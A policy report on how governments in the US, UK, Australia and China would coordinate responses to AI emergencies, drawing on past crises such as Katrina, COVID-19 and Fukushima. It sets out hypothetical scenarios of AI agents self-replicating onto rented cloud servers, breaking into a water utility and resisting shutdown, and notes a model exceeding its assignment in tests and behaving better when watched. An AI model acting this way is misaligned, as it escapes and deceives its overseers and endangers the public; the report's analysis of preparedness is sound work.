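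Its leadership also fits awkwardly with the cyber plan. Under PPD-41, the FBI deals with attackers, CISA deals with victims, and Clayton's office provides intelligence support. In an AI-enabled cyberattack, the government's most senior AI official would therefore have a supporting role, and the official building the AI reporting channel would come from a department that leads none of these three efforts. The president could resolve this with a phone call, but until then a developer might get instructions from both groups.

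Similar names could add to the confusion, and a report sent in the middle of the night could easily go to the wrong body. In November the Justice Department launched its own Super Intelligence Task Force to ensure that the technology is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", according to *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026). The task force could be useful after a theft or an attack, because the FBI is part of the same department.

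The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, tests frontier models for national security risks and works with developers largely through voluntary agreements. It could tell responders what a stolen model can do or help them interpret an agent's logs. But it has no field staff and cannot give orders to developers, so it is better suited to advising whichever agency leads.

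### The four cases

The table below applies existing American plans to the four cases. No agency has published an allocation like this, so some of it is inference from plans for other emergencies.

| Case | Plan that applies | Who leads | Where plans or duties collide | What no plan assigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model weights | Cyber plan, because someone has breached the developer's network | FBI on the thief, CISA on the network, National Intelligence on what spy agencies know | With military and intelligence decisions, if the copy is abroad | Judging what the thief can do with the model; stopping the copy from running |
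| AI agents outside human control | Cyber plan, but only once agents break into or disrupt computers | Nobody before that point; afterwards the three cyber leads | With the disaster framework, if essential services fail | Finding every copy; deciding when control has returned |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Cyber plan, plus the disaster framework if essential services fail | The three cyber leads; FEMA and the relevant department for the physical effects | Two coordinating groups at once; restoring services against preserving evidence | Getting the model's developer to cut off the attacker |
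| AI-enabled biological attack | Biological annex and the disaster framework | Health department on patients, FBI on the crime | Medical care against the criminal investigation | Checking whether the model gave other users the same help |

Cyber and biological incidents already have lead agencies, and the tasks not yet covered are fairly small. The FBI already asks technology companies for records, and an official could add AI developers to its contact list in an afternoon. Which agency leads has little effect on whether a company is legally required to comply, or how quickly.

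If a model's weights were stolen, the cyber plan would work well for securing the breached network, but it doesn't establish who would lead the response to the stolen copy. By the time CISA's engineers arrived, the thief would already have the weights, and the developer's own staff may be better at securing the network anyway. The government would urgently need to determine whether the thief could run the copy, and decide whether to warn hospitals and power companies and whether to try to disrupt a data centre in another country. Those decisions involve the FBI, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the State Department, and only the National Security Council or the president could settle a disagreement among them.

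No agency leads the response to AI agents outside human control in the early stages, when a response would be easiest. For example, an unreleased model might copy itself onto cloud machines that it rented with money it earned online. It may not have broken into anything, and the FBI would have no obvious suspect. CISA's job is to help the victim, but the cloud company would have lost nothing and would be getting paid. The intelligence agencies look mainly abroad, and there would be no evidence yet that the model is there.

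Now suppose that on the third day some of the copies break into a water company's systems. The cyber plan would now apply, and all three lead agencies would become involved. Under the plan, they would organise their response around the water company, even though finding the other copies is more important. The developer does not fit the plan's categories either, because it is partly a victim, partly the source of the problem and probably the best source of advice. An official would need to decide quickly whether to treat its engineers as colleagues or as witnesses, and the FBI and CISA might well disagree.

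### Britain

The British system has an advantage here, because the Cabinet Office coordinates any emergency that has no lead department yet. Under that rule, someone would be responsible for the copied model from the first hour, even if they knew very little about AI.

For more familiar cases, Britain also chooses the lead department by the kind of harm. The health department would lead on an epidemic and the Home Office on terrorism. The deliberate release of a pathogen would therefore involve both, much as it involves the health department and the FBI in the United States. In a cyberattack, the department responsible for the affected sector generally deals with the consequences, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, gives technical help. Either kind of incident could go to COBR if it grew large enough.

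For a loss of control, the obvious candidate to lead is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, because it includes the AI Security Institute, which probably knows more about how frontier models misbehave than any other part of the British government. But the department has much less practice at running emergencies than the Home Office. The Cabinet Office might reasonably decide to lead the response itself, since *The Amber Book* gives it that role in crises affecting the whole of government. Either choice could work, but officials would be making it during the incident.

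On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. Cabinet committees normally set policy rather than run emergencies, so the committee would not obviously replace COBR. It could make COBR's work easier by agreeing on a lead department in advance. As chair, Burnham could settle disputes between departments that each wanted to lead or each wanted to avoid it.

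### Australia

In its December 2025 National AI Plan, Australia's government decided to handle AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. That framework assigns each hazard a minister, a coordinating department and a national plan. *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, an Open Forum article by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors, argues that AI incidents match none of the listed hazards and would fall to the cyber authorities by default. The cybersecurity minister would lead and the Department of Home Affairs would coordinate.

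Their main argument rests on the framework's definition of a cyber incident as an event that affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. A chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon affects none of these. The chatbot is working, nobody has stolen any data, and a cyber team would have nothing to repair. Grundy and Sadler say much the same about a model that copies itself and resists shutdown, because the harm comes from the model's own behaviour and not from a compromised system.

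The argument is strong for the biological case but weaker for an agent that spreads, because such an agent will often have to break into a system, which is an ordinary cyber incident. This happened with the Medicare portal, so the Australian Signals Directorate was a sensible agency to call. The cyber response was slow, but probably because staff checked an inbox only once a day, rather than because the incident was treated as a cyber one.

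The Open Forum article is more persuasive on who would take part in the response. Australia handles large emergencies through its National Coordination Mechanism, which brings together governments, companies and others who can help. The mechanism can convene power and telephone companies quickly because officials already know them through critical infrastructure law and its associated forums. But that law does not treat frontier AI computing as a distinct source of risk. Most AI developers, data centre operators and safety researchers, many of them overseas, have never dealt with Australia's emergency managers.

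Grundy and Sadler therefore propose listing AI as an explicit hazard with a crisis plan. The plan would list possible actions, such as restricting access to a model or rolling back a service, and say who can authorise each one. Officials would also build contacts abroad, especially in the United States, and rehearse the arrangements. These preparations would be useful even if the cybersecurity minister remained in charge. Deciding who should lead instead is the hard part of adding a hazard to a list, and the proposal is less specific about that.

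### China

Open Forum says China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, which is true in a limited sense. China's National Emergency Response Plan, released in February 2025, lists "artificial intelligence security" with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need mass monitoring and prevention. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for systems of early warning and emergency response for AI.

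TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, then issued more detailed guidance in September 2025. It sorts incidents involving generative AI into four levels of severity and ten categories, which cover incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. Responders follow the four phases of China's emergency law: preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response and recovery. The guidance also recommends automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

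A Chinese official can place an AI incident on a national list and give it a severity level, while an American official can do so only by calling it a cyber incident. But the Chinese guidance is mainly addressed to companies that provide AI services, and it tells them to prepare, watch and act quickly. It does not specify who in government takes command when a model has escaped from one of those companies.

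Zhang and colleagues describe China's emergency preparedness mechanisms as underdeveloped. They find that its AI rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and much less with catastrophes. They propose that developers commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. This proposal belongs to the first two phases, before the emergency, and they compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

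Naming AI in the national plan still gives ministries and provinces a reason to prepare, and makes it harder for any of them to disclaim responsibility. But China seems closer to the United States on who would lead than the Australian article implies. The Cyberspace Administration, which registers public AI models, would be a natural choice to lead the response to an incident at a developer. Health authorities would become involved if the incident involved a pathogen.

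### One lead, several leads or the centre?

Governments could keep choosing the lead agency by the kind of harm, and there are good reasons to do so. In a cyberattack or an outbreak, the victims need agencies that know hospitals and power grids, and those agencies already have staff, legal powers and contacts. Most attackers will also use AI as one tool among several, so it would be odd to change the lead agency whenever investigators found that a chatbot had been used. By late 2026, that could mean changing it for a large share of serious cyberattacks.

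Choosing the lead agency by the type of harm fails when there is no harm yet, as with a stolen model that nobody has used. It also works badly when the harm changes. An incident might start with AI agents renting computers, continue with an attack on a water company and end with fuel shortages in three states. Each change would require a handover to a new lead agency, and past responses have often gone wrong where one agency's responsibility ended and another's began.

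Another option is to have one agency lead the response to every AI incident. A permanent agency could know the developers personally, keep people on call and learn from small incidents before a large one. There would be a strong case for it to lead during the first hours of a loss of control. But a new agency would have few powers and little operational experience, and it would be a mistake to put it in charge of an epidemic because the attacker had consulted a chatbot. An existing agency would have to take on more than it is now equipped to do. CAISI understands models but doesn't run operations, CISA runs operations but has lost staff, and the FBI is organized around finding a culprit.

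The third option is to direct everything from the White House or the Cabinet Office. Only the centre can overrule departments, and only the president or prime minister is likely to approve action against a data centre abroad. But the centre is small, and its senior people are busy with other matters. In Washington, the Super Intelligence Force might be the only body with the standing to shut down a leading American model, but it might hesitate to do so on uncertain evidence because it exists partly to secure American dominance in AI, according to The News International.

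A mixed arrangement looks better than any of these alone. The agencies that already lead the response to cyber and biological attacks should continue to do so, with AI specialists attached to their teams and one person responsible for dealing with the developer. For stolen weights and AI agents outside human control, a lead agency should be named in advance. In the United States, the FBI is a reasonable choice for theft because it is a criminal matter, provided that the National Security Council decides what to do about a copy held abroad.

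Choosing a lead agency is harder for a loss of control. CISA is perhaps the least bad candidate, because the work would largely be helping private companies find and remove the AI from their systems. A department that rarely works with private networks would be less prepared. CISA would still need more staff than it has now, and help from CAISI's testers.

That leaves the incidents nobody can classify at first, which may be most of them. The British rule is worth copying for these. One office in the White House should take responsibility from the first report and name a lead agency within a few hours. The Super Intelligence Force could be that office if the president gave it the job in writing and kept it staffed overnight. The National Security Council's staff could also do it, and they have more practice at getting departments to cooperate. Either would be better than leaving the FBI, CISA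 and the Pentagon to decide among themselves who leads while the developer waits.

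## What went wrong with coordination in past crises?

Even when a plan names a lead agency, officials may not agree on who leads. The United States had assigned the main roles for a catastrophic hurricane before 2005 and for a pandemic before 2020, yet officials were confused about who was in charge both times. Official reviews of those responses, Britain's COVID-19 response and cyber incidents describe similar failures: officials were unsure who led, they activated the plan late, or a private company held the evidence. In some cases, an exercise had already exposed the problem.

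### Two officials and one hurricane

Hurricane Katrina reached the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, and most of New Orleans flooded when its levees failed. The federal plan at the time, a predecessor of today's National Response Framework, divided leadership between two kinds of official. For each affected state, the president appointed a Federal Coordinating Officer, who could spend federal money and direct federal agencies. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also appoint a Principal Federal Official to coordinate the whole federal effort, but this official could not give the coordinating officers orders.

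The Secretary, Michael Chertoff, seems to have misunderstood the arrangement. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, the 2006 report of a House select committee, Chertoff made FEMA's director, Michael Brown, the Principal Federal Official on Tuesday evening and thought of him as a "battlefield commander". The plan gave the post no such command, and Brown had not taken the training it required. Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard soon replaced Brown and had the same problem. The department took almost two weeks to deal with it, by also making Allen the coordinating officer for Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama. One of FEMA's most respected coordinating officers resigned because of the confusion.

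The White House's own review was gentler and did not assign blame, according to WUTC's *White House Report* (2006). But the review also found "fundamental confusion" in federal planning.

Something similar could happen with the Super Intelligence Force. If the president sent one of its leaders to take charge of an AI incident, that person would have a title and access to the president, while the FBI and CISA kept working under the cyber plan. Giving both posts to Allen solved the problem in 2005 because one of the officials already held the necessary powers. Combining the posts might not be enough in an AI emergency, since it's possible that neither official would have the powers needed.

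### An exercise and then a pandemic

In August 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a four-day exercise about a new strain of bird flu spreading between people. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. The plans made HHS the lead agency, but some participants thought this meant leading the entire response, while others thought HHS led only the medical side and FEMA managed the wider consequences.

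HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes an exercise in which coordination went badly. State officials did not know where to send information, and two agencies each sent briefings to the National Security Council. One reason was that presidential directives from 2003 and 2016 differed on who led.

HHS also lacked something more basic, a way to assign tasks to other departments. After a presidential declaration, FEMA can assign work to other agencies and pay for it from its disaster fund. HHS would probably have had to ask Congress for the money, which can take two months or more.

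The final report is dated January 2020, the month of the first confirmed American case of COVID-19, so there was hardly any time to act on it. On 18 March President Trump told FEMA's administrator that the agency would lead the response, and it took over the next day. *FEMA’s Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response* (Lee, Horn and colleagues, 2022) points out that this went against federal doctrine and the main scenarios in the pandemic plans. FEMA had never led the response to a public health emergency.

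FEMA's *Pandemic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2021) gives a fairly favourable account of coordination during the pandemic. The agency set up a Unified Coordination Group with HHS, its first, and reports that coordination improved over time, but staff often did not understand what the group was for or when to consult it. The report is a self-assessment, though it draws on hundreds of interviews and more than 7,000 survey responses.

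By September, roles were changing again as some of the work on medical supplies moved to HHS. Six months after FEMA had taken charge, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that FEMA and HHS "immediately" document who would do what.

A smaller episode from the same months may be a closer match for an AI incident. Between January and March 2020, federal agencies brought home about 1,100 people from Wuhan and from a cruise ship in Japan. According to The Hill's *Watchdog report faults chaotic and unsafe response to early pandemic overseas evacuations*, GAO found that the agencies fought over who was in charge and whether this was an "evacuation" or a "repatriation". These disputes led to confusion and safety lapses. Officials could easily have a similar argument about whether a self-copying model counts as a cyber incident.

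COVID-19 also shows that a lead agency needs the authority to assign work to other agencies and the money to pay for it. If the White House named CISA in advance as the lead for a loss of control without giving it both, CISA would be in much the same position as HHS. But some AI incidents would move faster than the pandemic did. FEMA took over about eight weeks after the first American case, and in that time AI agents could spread too widely for anyone to find them all.

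### Would the centre do better?

Britain had clearly put its health department in charge of pandemics. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that this was the wrong choice. A pandemic affects borders, schools and the economy, and the health department cannot settle those matters. For example, it would need the Home Office to set up health checks at the border, and the Treasury might reasonably object to the cost of supporting people who could not work.

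The arrangement had also narrowed what officials considered. The health department official responsible for pandemic preparedness told the inquiry that she was not aware of any conversations about closing borders or about mass quarantine.

Hallett therefore recommended abolishing the lead department model for "whole-system" emergencies (those that affect the entire country and most of its government) and putting the Cabinet Office in charge. The recommendation covers only preparation. The prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office had already taken over the response in practice.

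Hallett also cites an internal government review from 2022, which found that the lead department approach can "stall" in new kinds of crisis. Departments are sometimes reluctant to take responsibility, and the Cabinet Office is sometimes "reluctant to relinquish it". An AI emergency could produce both problems at once.

Ministers did not accept the central recommendation. In its response, the UK Government (2025) kept lead departments even for catastrophic risks, while giving the Cabinet Office a larger role. It argued that the department that handles an issue daily understands it best and already knows the people involved. This argument is reasonable for a pandemic, where the health department knows the hospitals, but weaker for a loss of control over AI, because no department has much experience of one.

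The inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, makes central leadership look less attractive. *Covid Inquiry*, an article by Markson (2025), describes the report's finding that a toxic and chaotic culture at the centre of government made advice and decisions worse. The prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office also struggled to recruit senior leaders. Hallett had wanted to give one of these offices more responsibility. The two reports' findings are compatible, but a plan that sends every hard AI decision to the prime minister's office depends heavily on who works there.

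Britain has since made its arrangements more specific. In March 2026 the government said that two Cabinet committees would by default handle a crisis, one for strategy and one for operations, and that officials had drafted a separate operating plan for each catastrophic risk (UK Government, 2026). The national risk register classes AI as a chronic risk, so there is probably no such plan for a loss of control over AI, and the Cabinet Office would have to start from the general rules in *The Amber Book*.

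The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's reports apply less well to narrower incidents. If someone stole a model's weights but had not yet used them, ministers would not need to close schools or support millions of workers. A lead department could handle most of the work, as long as the centre of government could quickly decide the rest. The inquiry recommended using COBR as the first structure in a pandemic and planning in advance how to move on from it. Such planning would also be useful after a theft, because a stolen model could remain a threat for months after COBR stopped meeting.

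### Plans that start late

The federal disaster plan in effect during Katrina had an annex for catastrophes so large that local officials might be unable to ask for help. In an ordinary disaster, states request help and the federal government supplies it, which emergency managers call a "pull" system. Under the annex, federal agencies would switch to a "push" system and send supplies and rescuers without waiting for a request.

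Few disasters have come with more warning than Hurricane Katrina. Fifty-six hours before landfall, there was a very high chance that three-quarters of New Orleans would flood, a scenario that emergency managers had studied and rehearsed perhaps more than any other. But Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff never invoked the National Response Plan's Catastrophic Incident Annex, which was written for catastrophes. He also waited until about 36 hours after landfall to convene the senior officials who were supposed to look several days ahead. His department later argued that the annex applied only to events with little or no notice, but the House committee that investigated the response rejected this reading.

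The plan listed conditions for using the annex, such as mass casualties or a mass evacuation, but they had no effect until the Secretary recognised that they had been met. Nobody had properly rehearsed using the annex, so federal staff had little practice at acting without a request. In Louisiana, some spoken requests went unanswered because FEMA officials were waiting for written versions.

Officials also spent a night waiting for confirmation that a levee in New Orleans had broken, although a colleague had seen the breach. Marty Bahamonde, who worked for FEMA, saw it while flying over the city on Monday evening and telephoned Brown at about seven. A written version of his report reached the White House just after midnight, but staff there did not consider the breach confirmed until about 6:30 a.m., partly because an earlier report from army engineers had not confirmed it. Ken Rapuano, the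 deputy homeland security adviser, said that knowing sooner would have changed nothing. This is hard to accept, because a breach meant that the whole city would need evacuating. On Tuesday, an official at the Superdome stadium who could see the water rising made the first federal decision to get buses.

Britain delayed longer in 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. The figure depends on the model, but when infections are doubling every few days, a week's delay means several times as many cases. Officials who waited for a stronger case were left with harsher options. The inquiry also found that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

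AI agents that copy themselves could also multiply while officials looked for proof, which is a good argument for agreeing on triggers beforehand. But a false alarm could itself do serious harm if it led the government to get a company to switch off a model that hospitals and banks rely on. By comparison, when FEMA sends ice to a town that doesn't need it, the government loses some money and perhaps delays a delivery elsewhere.

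A plan can set different triggers for different steps. A single credible report should be enough to alert the right people, preserve the logs and put specialists on a call with the developer. Shutting down a widely used model requires better evidence. During Katrina, even the easy steps started late. The senior officials' group could easily have met on the Saturday before landfall.

### When a company has the evidence

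Public agencies can see hurricanes and viruses, but the government learned of the SolarWinds breach only after a private security company, FireEye, discovered it in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own networks. By then, Russian intelligence hackers had spent more than a year inside SolarWinds' systems. They hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, which many federal agencies used, and close to 18,000 customers received an affected update.

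Federal agencies then used the cyber plan largely as intended. The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, with support from the National Security Agency. GAO's January 2022 review found that bringing agencies and companies together in one forum had improved coordination, but that sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult. Some evidence was missing because agencies had preserved their data to different standards.

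An AI incident would be harder to investigate than SolarWinds, because the transcripts that explain an AI agent's behaviour are usually with its developer, while the agencies among SolarWinds' customers could at least search their own networks. FireEye was also a victim with a professional interest in exposing the attackers, whereas a developer that reported a loss of control would be exposing a failure of its own product.

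The attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 raised the separate question of whom a company should call, which PPD-41 had supposedly settled almost five years earlier. Criminals encrypted files on Colonial's business network, and the company shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. Colonial called the FBI, which brought in CISA. CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told senators a few days later that the company would probably not have contacted CISA otherwise.

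The White House then put the Energy Department in charge of the federal response because the public was worried about petrol. Although the Transportation Security Administration oversaw pipeline security, the choice was sensible because it gave the government one department to manage the shortage while the FBI pursued the criminals. The response to an AI-enabled attack on a pipeline could be organized the same way, with someone added to deal with the model's developer.

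Colonial Pipeline made most of the important decisions itself. It chose to stop the pipeline, pay a ransom of about $4.4 million and restart five days later. The government could accept this because it also wanted the fuel moving again. An AI developer's interests might differ more from the government's, particularly if officials wanted a profitable model switched off and the company thought they were overreacting.

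### Do reviews change anything?

Reviews sometimes lead to quick changes. Within weeks of the Colonial attack, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required major pipeline companies to report cyber incidents to CISA. After Katrina, a 2006 law clarified that FEMA could send urgent help without a state's request. Both changes were specific, and TSA and Congress had the power to impose them.

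The wider record is discouraging. Nextgov's *Katrina report lists 125 fixes* (2006) described the recommendations from the White House review of Katrina and noted that an expert was already questioning whether Congress would pay for them. According to the Press Herald, GAO found in 2022 that HHS had implemented 33 (29%) of the 115 recommendations GAO had made to it since fiscal year 2007 about leading and coordinating public health emergencies.

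GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reported that HHS still had not developed clear roles and responsibilities or tested them in exercises, more than three years after the Crimson Contagion exercise and after a real pandemic had raised the same question. HHS also lacked a connected system for tracking public health emergencies in near real time, which the law had required since 2006.

Progress has stayed slow since then. HHS implemented four of GAO's 35 priority recommendations in the year to May 2025, according to GAO (2025), and another four of 35 in the following year. New additions had brought the total to 38 by the time of GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). These figures reflect emergency work less directly than the earlier count does, because the priority list also covers matters such as improper Medicare payments. An open recommendation can also be partly complete.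 In testimony about FEMA's role in the pandemic, GAO said agencies had not fully implemented many of its earlier recommendations but had often taken steps towards them.

Part of the explanation may be that agencies can easily agree to "clarify roles" but find it hard to do. HHS and FEMA can each accept the recommendation without giving anything up, but settling their roles would take money or authority from one of them. Staff turnover may also contribute. Civil Service World reported the British inquiry's finding that turnover among officials and ministers had erased the memory of past exercises. Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and Hallett said in a statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* that the government had never properly tested it. When the pandemic came, ministers neither applied the strategy nor adapted it.

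In May 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a permanent US body of officials and private experts set up to learn from cyber incidents. Its supporters compared it to the board that investigates plane crashes, but it could not compel companies to give evidence. Biden's order told it to begin with the events around SolarWinds, which had helped prompt its creation. The board instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and never carried out a separate review of SolarWinds.

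The board could still be useful. In 2024 it found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service, and criticised the company's security culture in unusually direct terms. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, which was still investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

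An AI review board set up the same way would have the same weaknesses. It would depend on developers for transcripts, and a new administration could dismiss its members before they finished. Congress could address both problems by creating the board in law and giving it the power to demand records. The board could still only recommend changes, so someone in government would need to be answerable for each one. The British government has taken a modest step in that direction by tracking its Covid commitments on a public dashboard.

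### The case for improvisation

Some of the evidence in these reviews counts against having one chain of command that everybody follows. Much of what went well happened because people ignored the normal procedure. If everyone had waited for Chertoff to invoke the annex during Katrina, federal help would have arrived even later.

Craig Fugate, who ran emergency management in Florida, sent search teams, water and ice into Mississippi before the formal requests had come through. He wrote to FEMA officials that the "paper work can follow". Bill Carwile, the coordinating officer in Mississippi, replied that Fugate was doing the right thing and promised to sort out the forms afterwards. States also sent people and equipment through an existing mutual aid agreement, which was widely praised. FEMA had improvised in a similar way in 1992, when it sent supplies to Hawaii after Hurricane Iniki before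 local officials asked. It did better there than it had after Hurricane Andrew in Florida.

A second reporting channel can also help, but only if the people receiving its reports are willing to believe them. The Coast Guard took Bahamonde up in a helicopter because its officers thought he could get word to Washington faster than their own chain of command could. The White House received his correct eyewitness report but set it aside.

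Critics of tidy organisation charts have a good point, but improvisation in 2005 depended on things that took years to build. Fugate and Carwile had worked together through Florida's 2004 hurricane season and trusted each other. They had supplies and the authority to release them. The House committee also found that the switch to a push system was uncoordinated and took several days, while people waited on rooftops.

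Few officials have that sort of relationship with the engineers at an AI company. Mengesha and colleagues' tentative ratings also suggest that improvisation would work worst in a severe loss of control.

The harm from poor coordination also depends on the kind of action. Delivering water twice to the same town does little damage, and two agencies looking independently for signs of a stolen model may find more than one would. But if one agency shuts down a server while another is watching it to trace an AI agent's other copies, the second agency loses its lead. A plan could let officials share warnings, send experts and preserve records on their own initiative, but require a single decision-maker for anything that would alert an adversary or destroy evidence.

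## Could a government get the technical expertise it needs in time?

Whoever leads a response has to know what has gone wrong and what might fix it. In a technical emergency, the people who know this best often work for the company whose equipment failed. Governments faced this problem during the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 and the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011.

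### A bubble, an oil well and a tsunami

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island began losing its cooling water. The emergency cooling system came on, but the operators did not realise what kind of accident they had and turned it off, according to Physics Today's coverage of the official findings. The core overheated, and the metal around the fuel reacted with water to produce hydrogen, which collected in a bubble at the top of the reactor vessel.

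The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had plenty of nuclear engineers, but many were at headquarters and had poor information. On the Friday, they quickly calculated how much radiation people at the edge of the site would receive if the plant vented gas. They got 12 milligrays an hour, according to Devanney's critical account, *The NRC at Three Mile Island*. By coincidence, a helicopter crew had just measured the same level directly above the plant, where radiation was much higher than on the ground. NRC officials took the reading as confirmation and recommended an evacuation.

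Over the weekend, NRC engineers calculated that oxygen was building up in the bubble and could make it explosive within days. Victor Stello, a senior NRC engineer at the site, thought they were wrong, because hydrogen in the cooling water would combine with the oxygen before it could collect. Stello was right, but his colleagues were still arguing about it when President Carter visited on Sunday. Local officials were told almost nothing. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* describes how the governor's office turned to the NRC's Harold Denton and stopped inviting the head of the state's own emergency agency to its briefings.

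After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded on 20 April 2010, the government initially relied on numbers from BP, which owned the well. Four days after the explosion, the unified command announced a leak of 1,000 barrels a day. That figure probably came from BP, and it remains unclear how it was calculated, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Policy Brief*. The official estimate soon rose to 5,000 barrels a day and stayed there for most of May. The Coast Guard used that estimate to plan how much chemical dispersant to spray, while BP came to use higher figures in its own planning. BP later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over its flow estimates.

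Independent scientists gave much higher figures, and the official ones gradually caught up. On 27 May, a federal panel announced a flow of 12,000 to 19,000 barrels a day, but some of its members told PBS NewsHour that this was only the lower end of their estimate (*Government Raises Estimates of Oil Flow*). In June, experts who had measured the flow from underwater video agreed with Energy Department scientists on 35,000 to 60,000 (*Deepwater Horizon Release Estimate of Rate by PIV*). Scientists finally estimated that the well leaked 62,000 barrels a day at first and 53,000 just before BP capped it on 15 July. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *U.S. Scientific Teams Refine Estimates of Oil Flow from BP's Well* put the uncertainty at about 10%.

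Some government scientists had wanted to warn the public sooner. In late April or early May, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration asked to publish its worst-case models, but the White House budget office did not want them released, according to South Carolina Public Radio's *White House Suppressed Oil Flow Estimates, Federal Commission Reports* (2010). This account comes from a preliminary paper by the staff of the presidential commission on the spill. The low figures may have done less harm than they appear to have, because the government was scaling its response to "an unquantified worst-case scenario", according to the same paper, as quoted in Borkowski (2010). But outsiders had too little data to check and correct the estimates. The commission found that the panel's estimates might have improved faster if it had published more of its data, according to PBS's *Federal Government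 Underestimated, Underreported Oil Spill Size*.

The government did eventually find good people. *A look back as scientists raced to estimate oil flow* (Krotz, 2011) recounts how six scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory "dropped everything" in early June, about six weeks after the explosion, to estimate the flow. Even with better estimates, the government depended on BP and its contractors to cap the well, because only the industry had the equipment to work a mile under the sea.

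In Japan, the regulator lacked both information and people who could explain it. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 knocked out the power needed to cool the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. Around five that afternoon, Prime Minister Naoto Kan summoned the head of the nuclear safety agency, Nobuaki Terasaka, and asked him to explain the plant's condition. The Japanese government's inquiry describes the meeting in *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*. Terasaka had trained as an economist and could not give Kan the technical advice he wanted.

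The plant's owner, TEPCO, did not tell the agency or the prime minister's office that it was having trouble venting the first reactor. The prime minister's office then broke the chain of command by going to the site to give instructions itself, according to Nuclear Engineering International's account of the parliamentary inquiry. An off-site emergency centre could not operate because it had no power.

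Officials also had a computer system, SPEEDI, for forecasting where radioactive material would drift. They did not know how much the reactors had released, so the system could not forecast doses, and they made little use of it in planning evacuations. It could still have shown them roughly which way the material would drift, and some residents fled along the path of the fallout. The government inquiry's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* counts the use of SPEEDI among the problems in the response. Japan seems to have been slow to learn from this. The 10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022) found that politicians and scientists were still failing to work together during COVID-19.

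More experts would have helped Kan, but they would not have resolved the NRC's argument about the bubble or got the worst-case oil figures published. An AI emergency could easily go wrong in all these ways. For example, the developer's first guess about what a stolen model can do might become the official estimate because nobody in government has another.

### What responders would have to do

Responders would need to read an agent's logs to find the step where it left its assigned task, then check what happened just before. In the visa case, a practice form had failed to load. Logs from a single run can be long, and the reasoning a model writes down isn't always an accurate account of why it acted.

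Investigators may also need to work out which model is running. If police seize a server, an engineer can compare its copy of the weights with the developer's, and will usually recognise the model even if someone has trained it further. Without the weights, investigators can only send the system questions and compare its answers with those of known models. This is weaker evidence, because a user can change how a model answers by giving it different instructions.

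Testers judge what the model can do by giving it tasks such as breaking into a practice network. A success is stronger evidence than a failure, since someone with better tools or more computing power might succeed with the same model. The developer will often have run similar tests before release, and a government team could start from those results if it knew enough to spot what the tests left out.

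The hardest job may be deciding whether a fix has worked. In the UK institute's hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 exceeded its assignment in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. If engineers then reduced the true rate to 2%, another 43 runs would show no violations about 42% of the time, and an official might reasonably conclude that the problem was gone. It takes roughly 300 runs without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Even a 1% rate would be high for a model that does millions of tasks a day. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

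Few people can do all of this, and fewer still also understand power grids or pathogens. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 study by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI and two other organisations, draws on interviews with American officials and outside specialists, who described experts in both AI and a second field as exceedingly rare. Such people are useful partly as translators, because two teams of specialists can take longer to develop a shared vocabulary than the crisis lasts.

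### Who works for governments now

When the study came out, CAISI, the American testing centre, had just over 20 staff, who covered machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post staffed around the clock takes at least four people. The whole centre could fill about five such posts, with nobody left to do its normal work.

Its position has since become less stable. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. One director lasted only days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The centre has stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI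 safety*, 2026).

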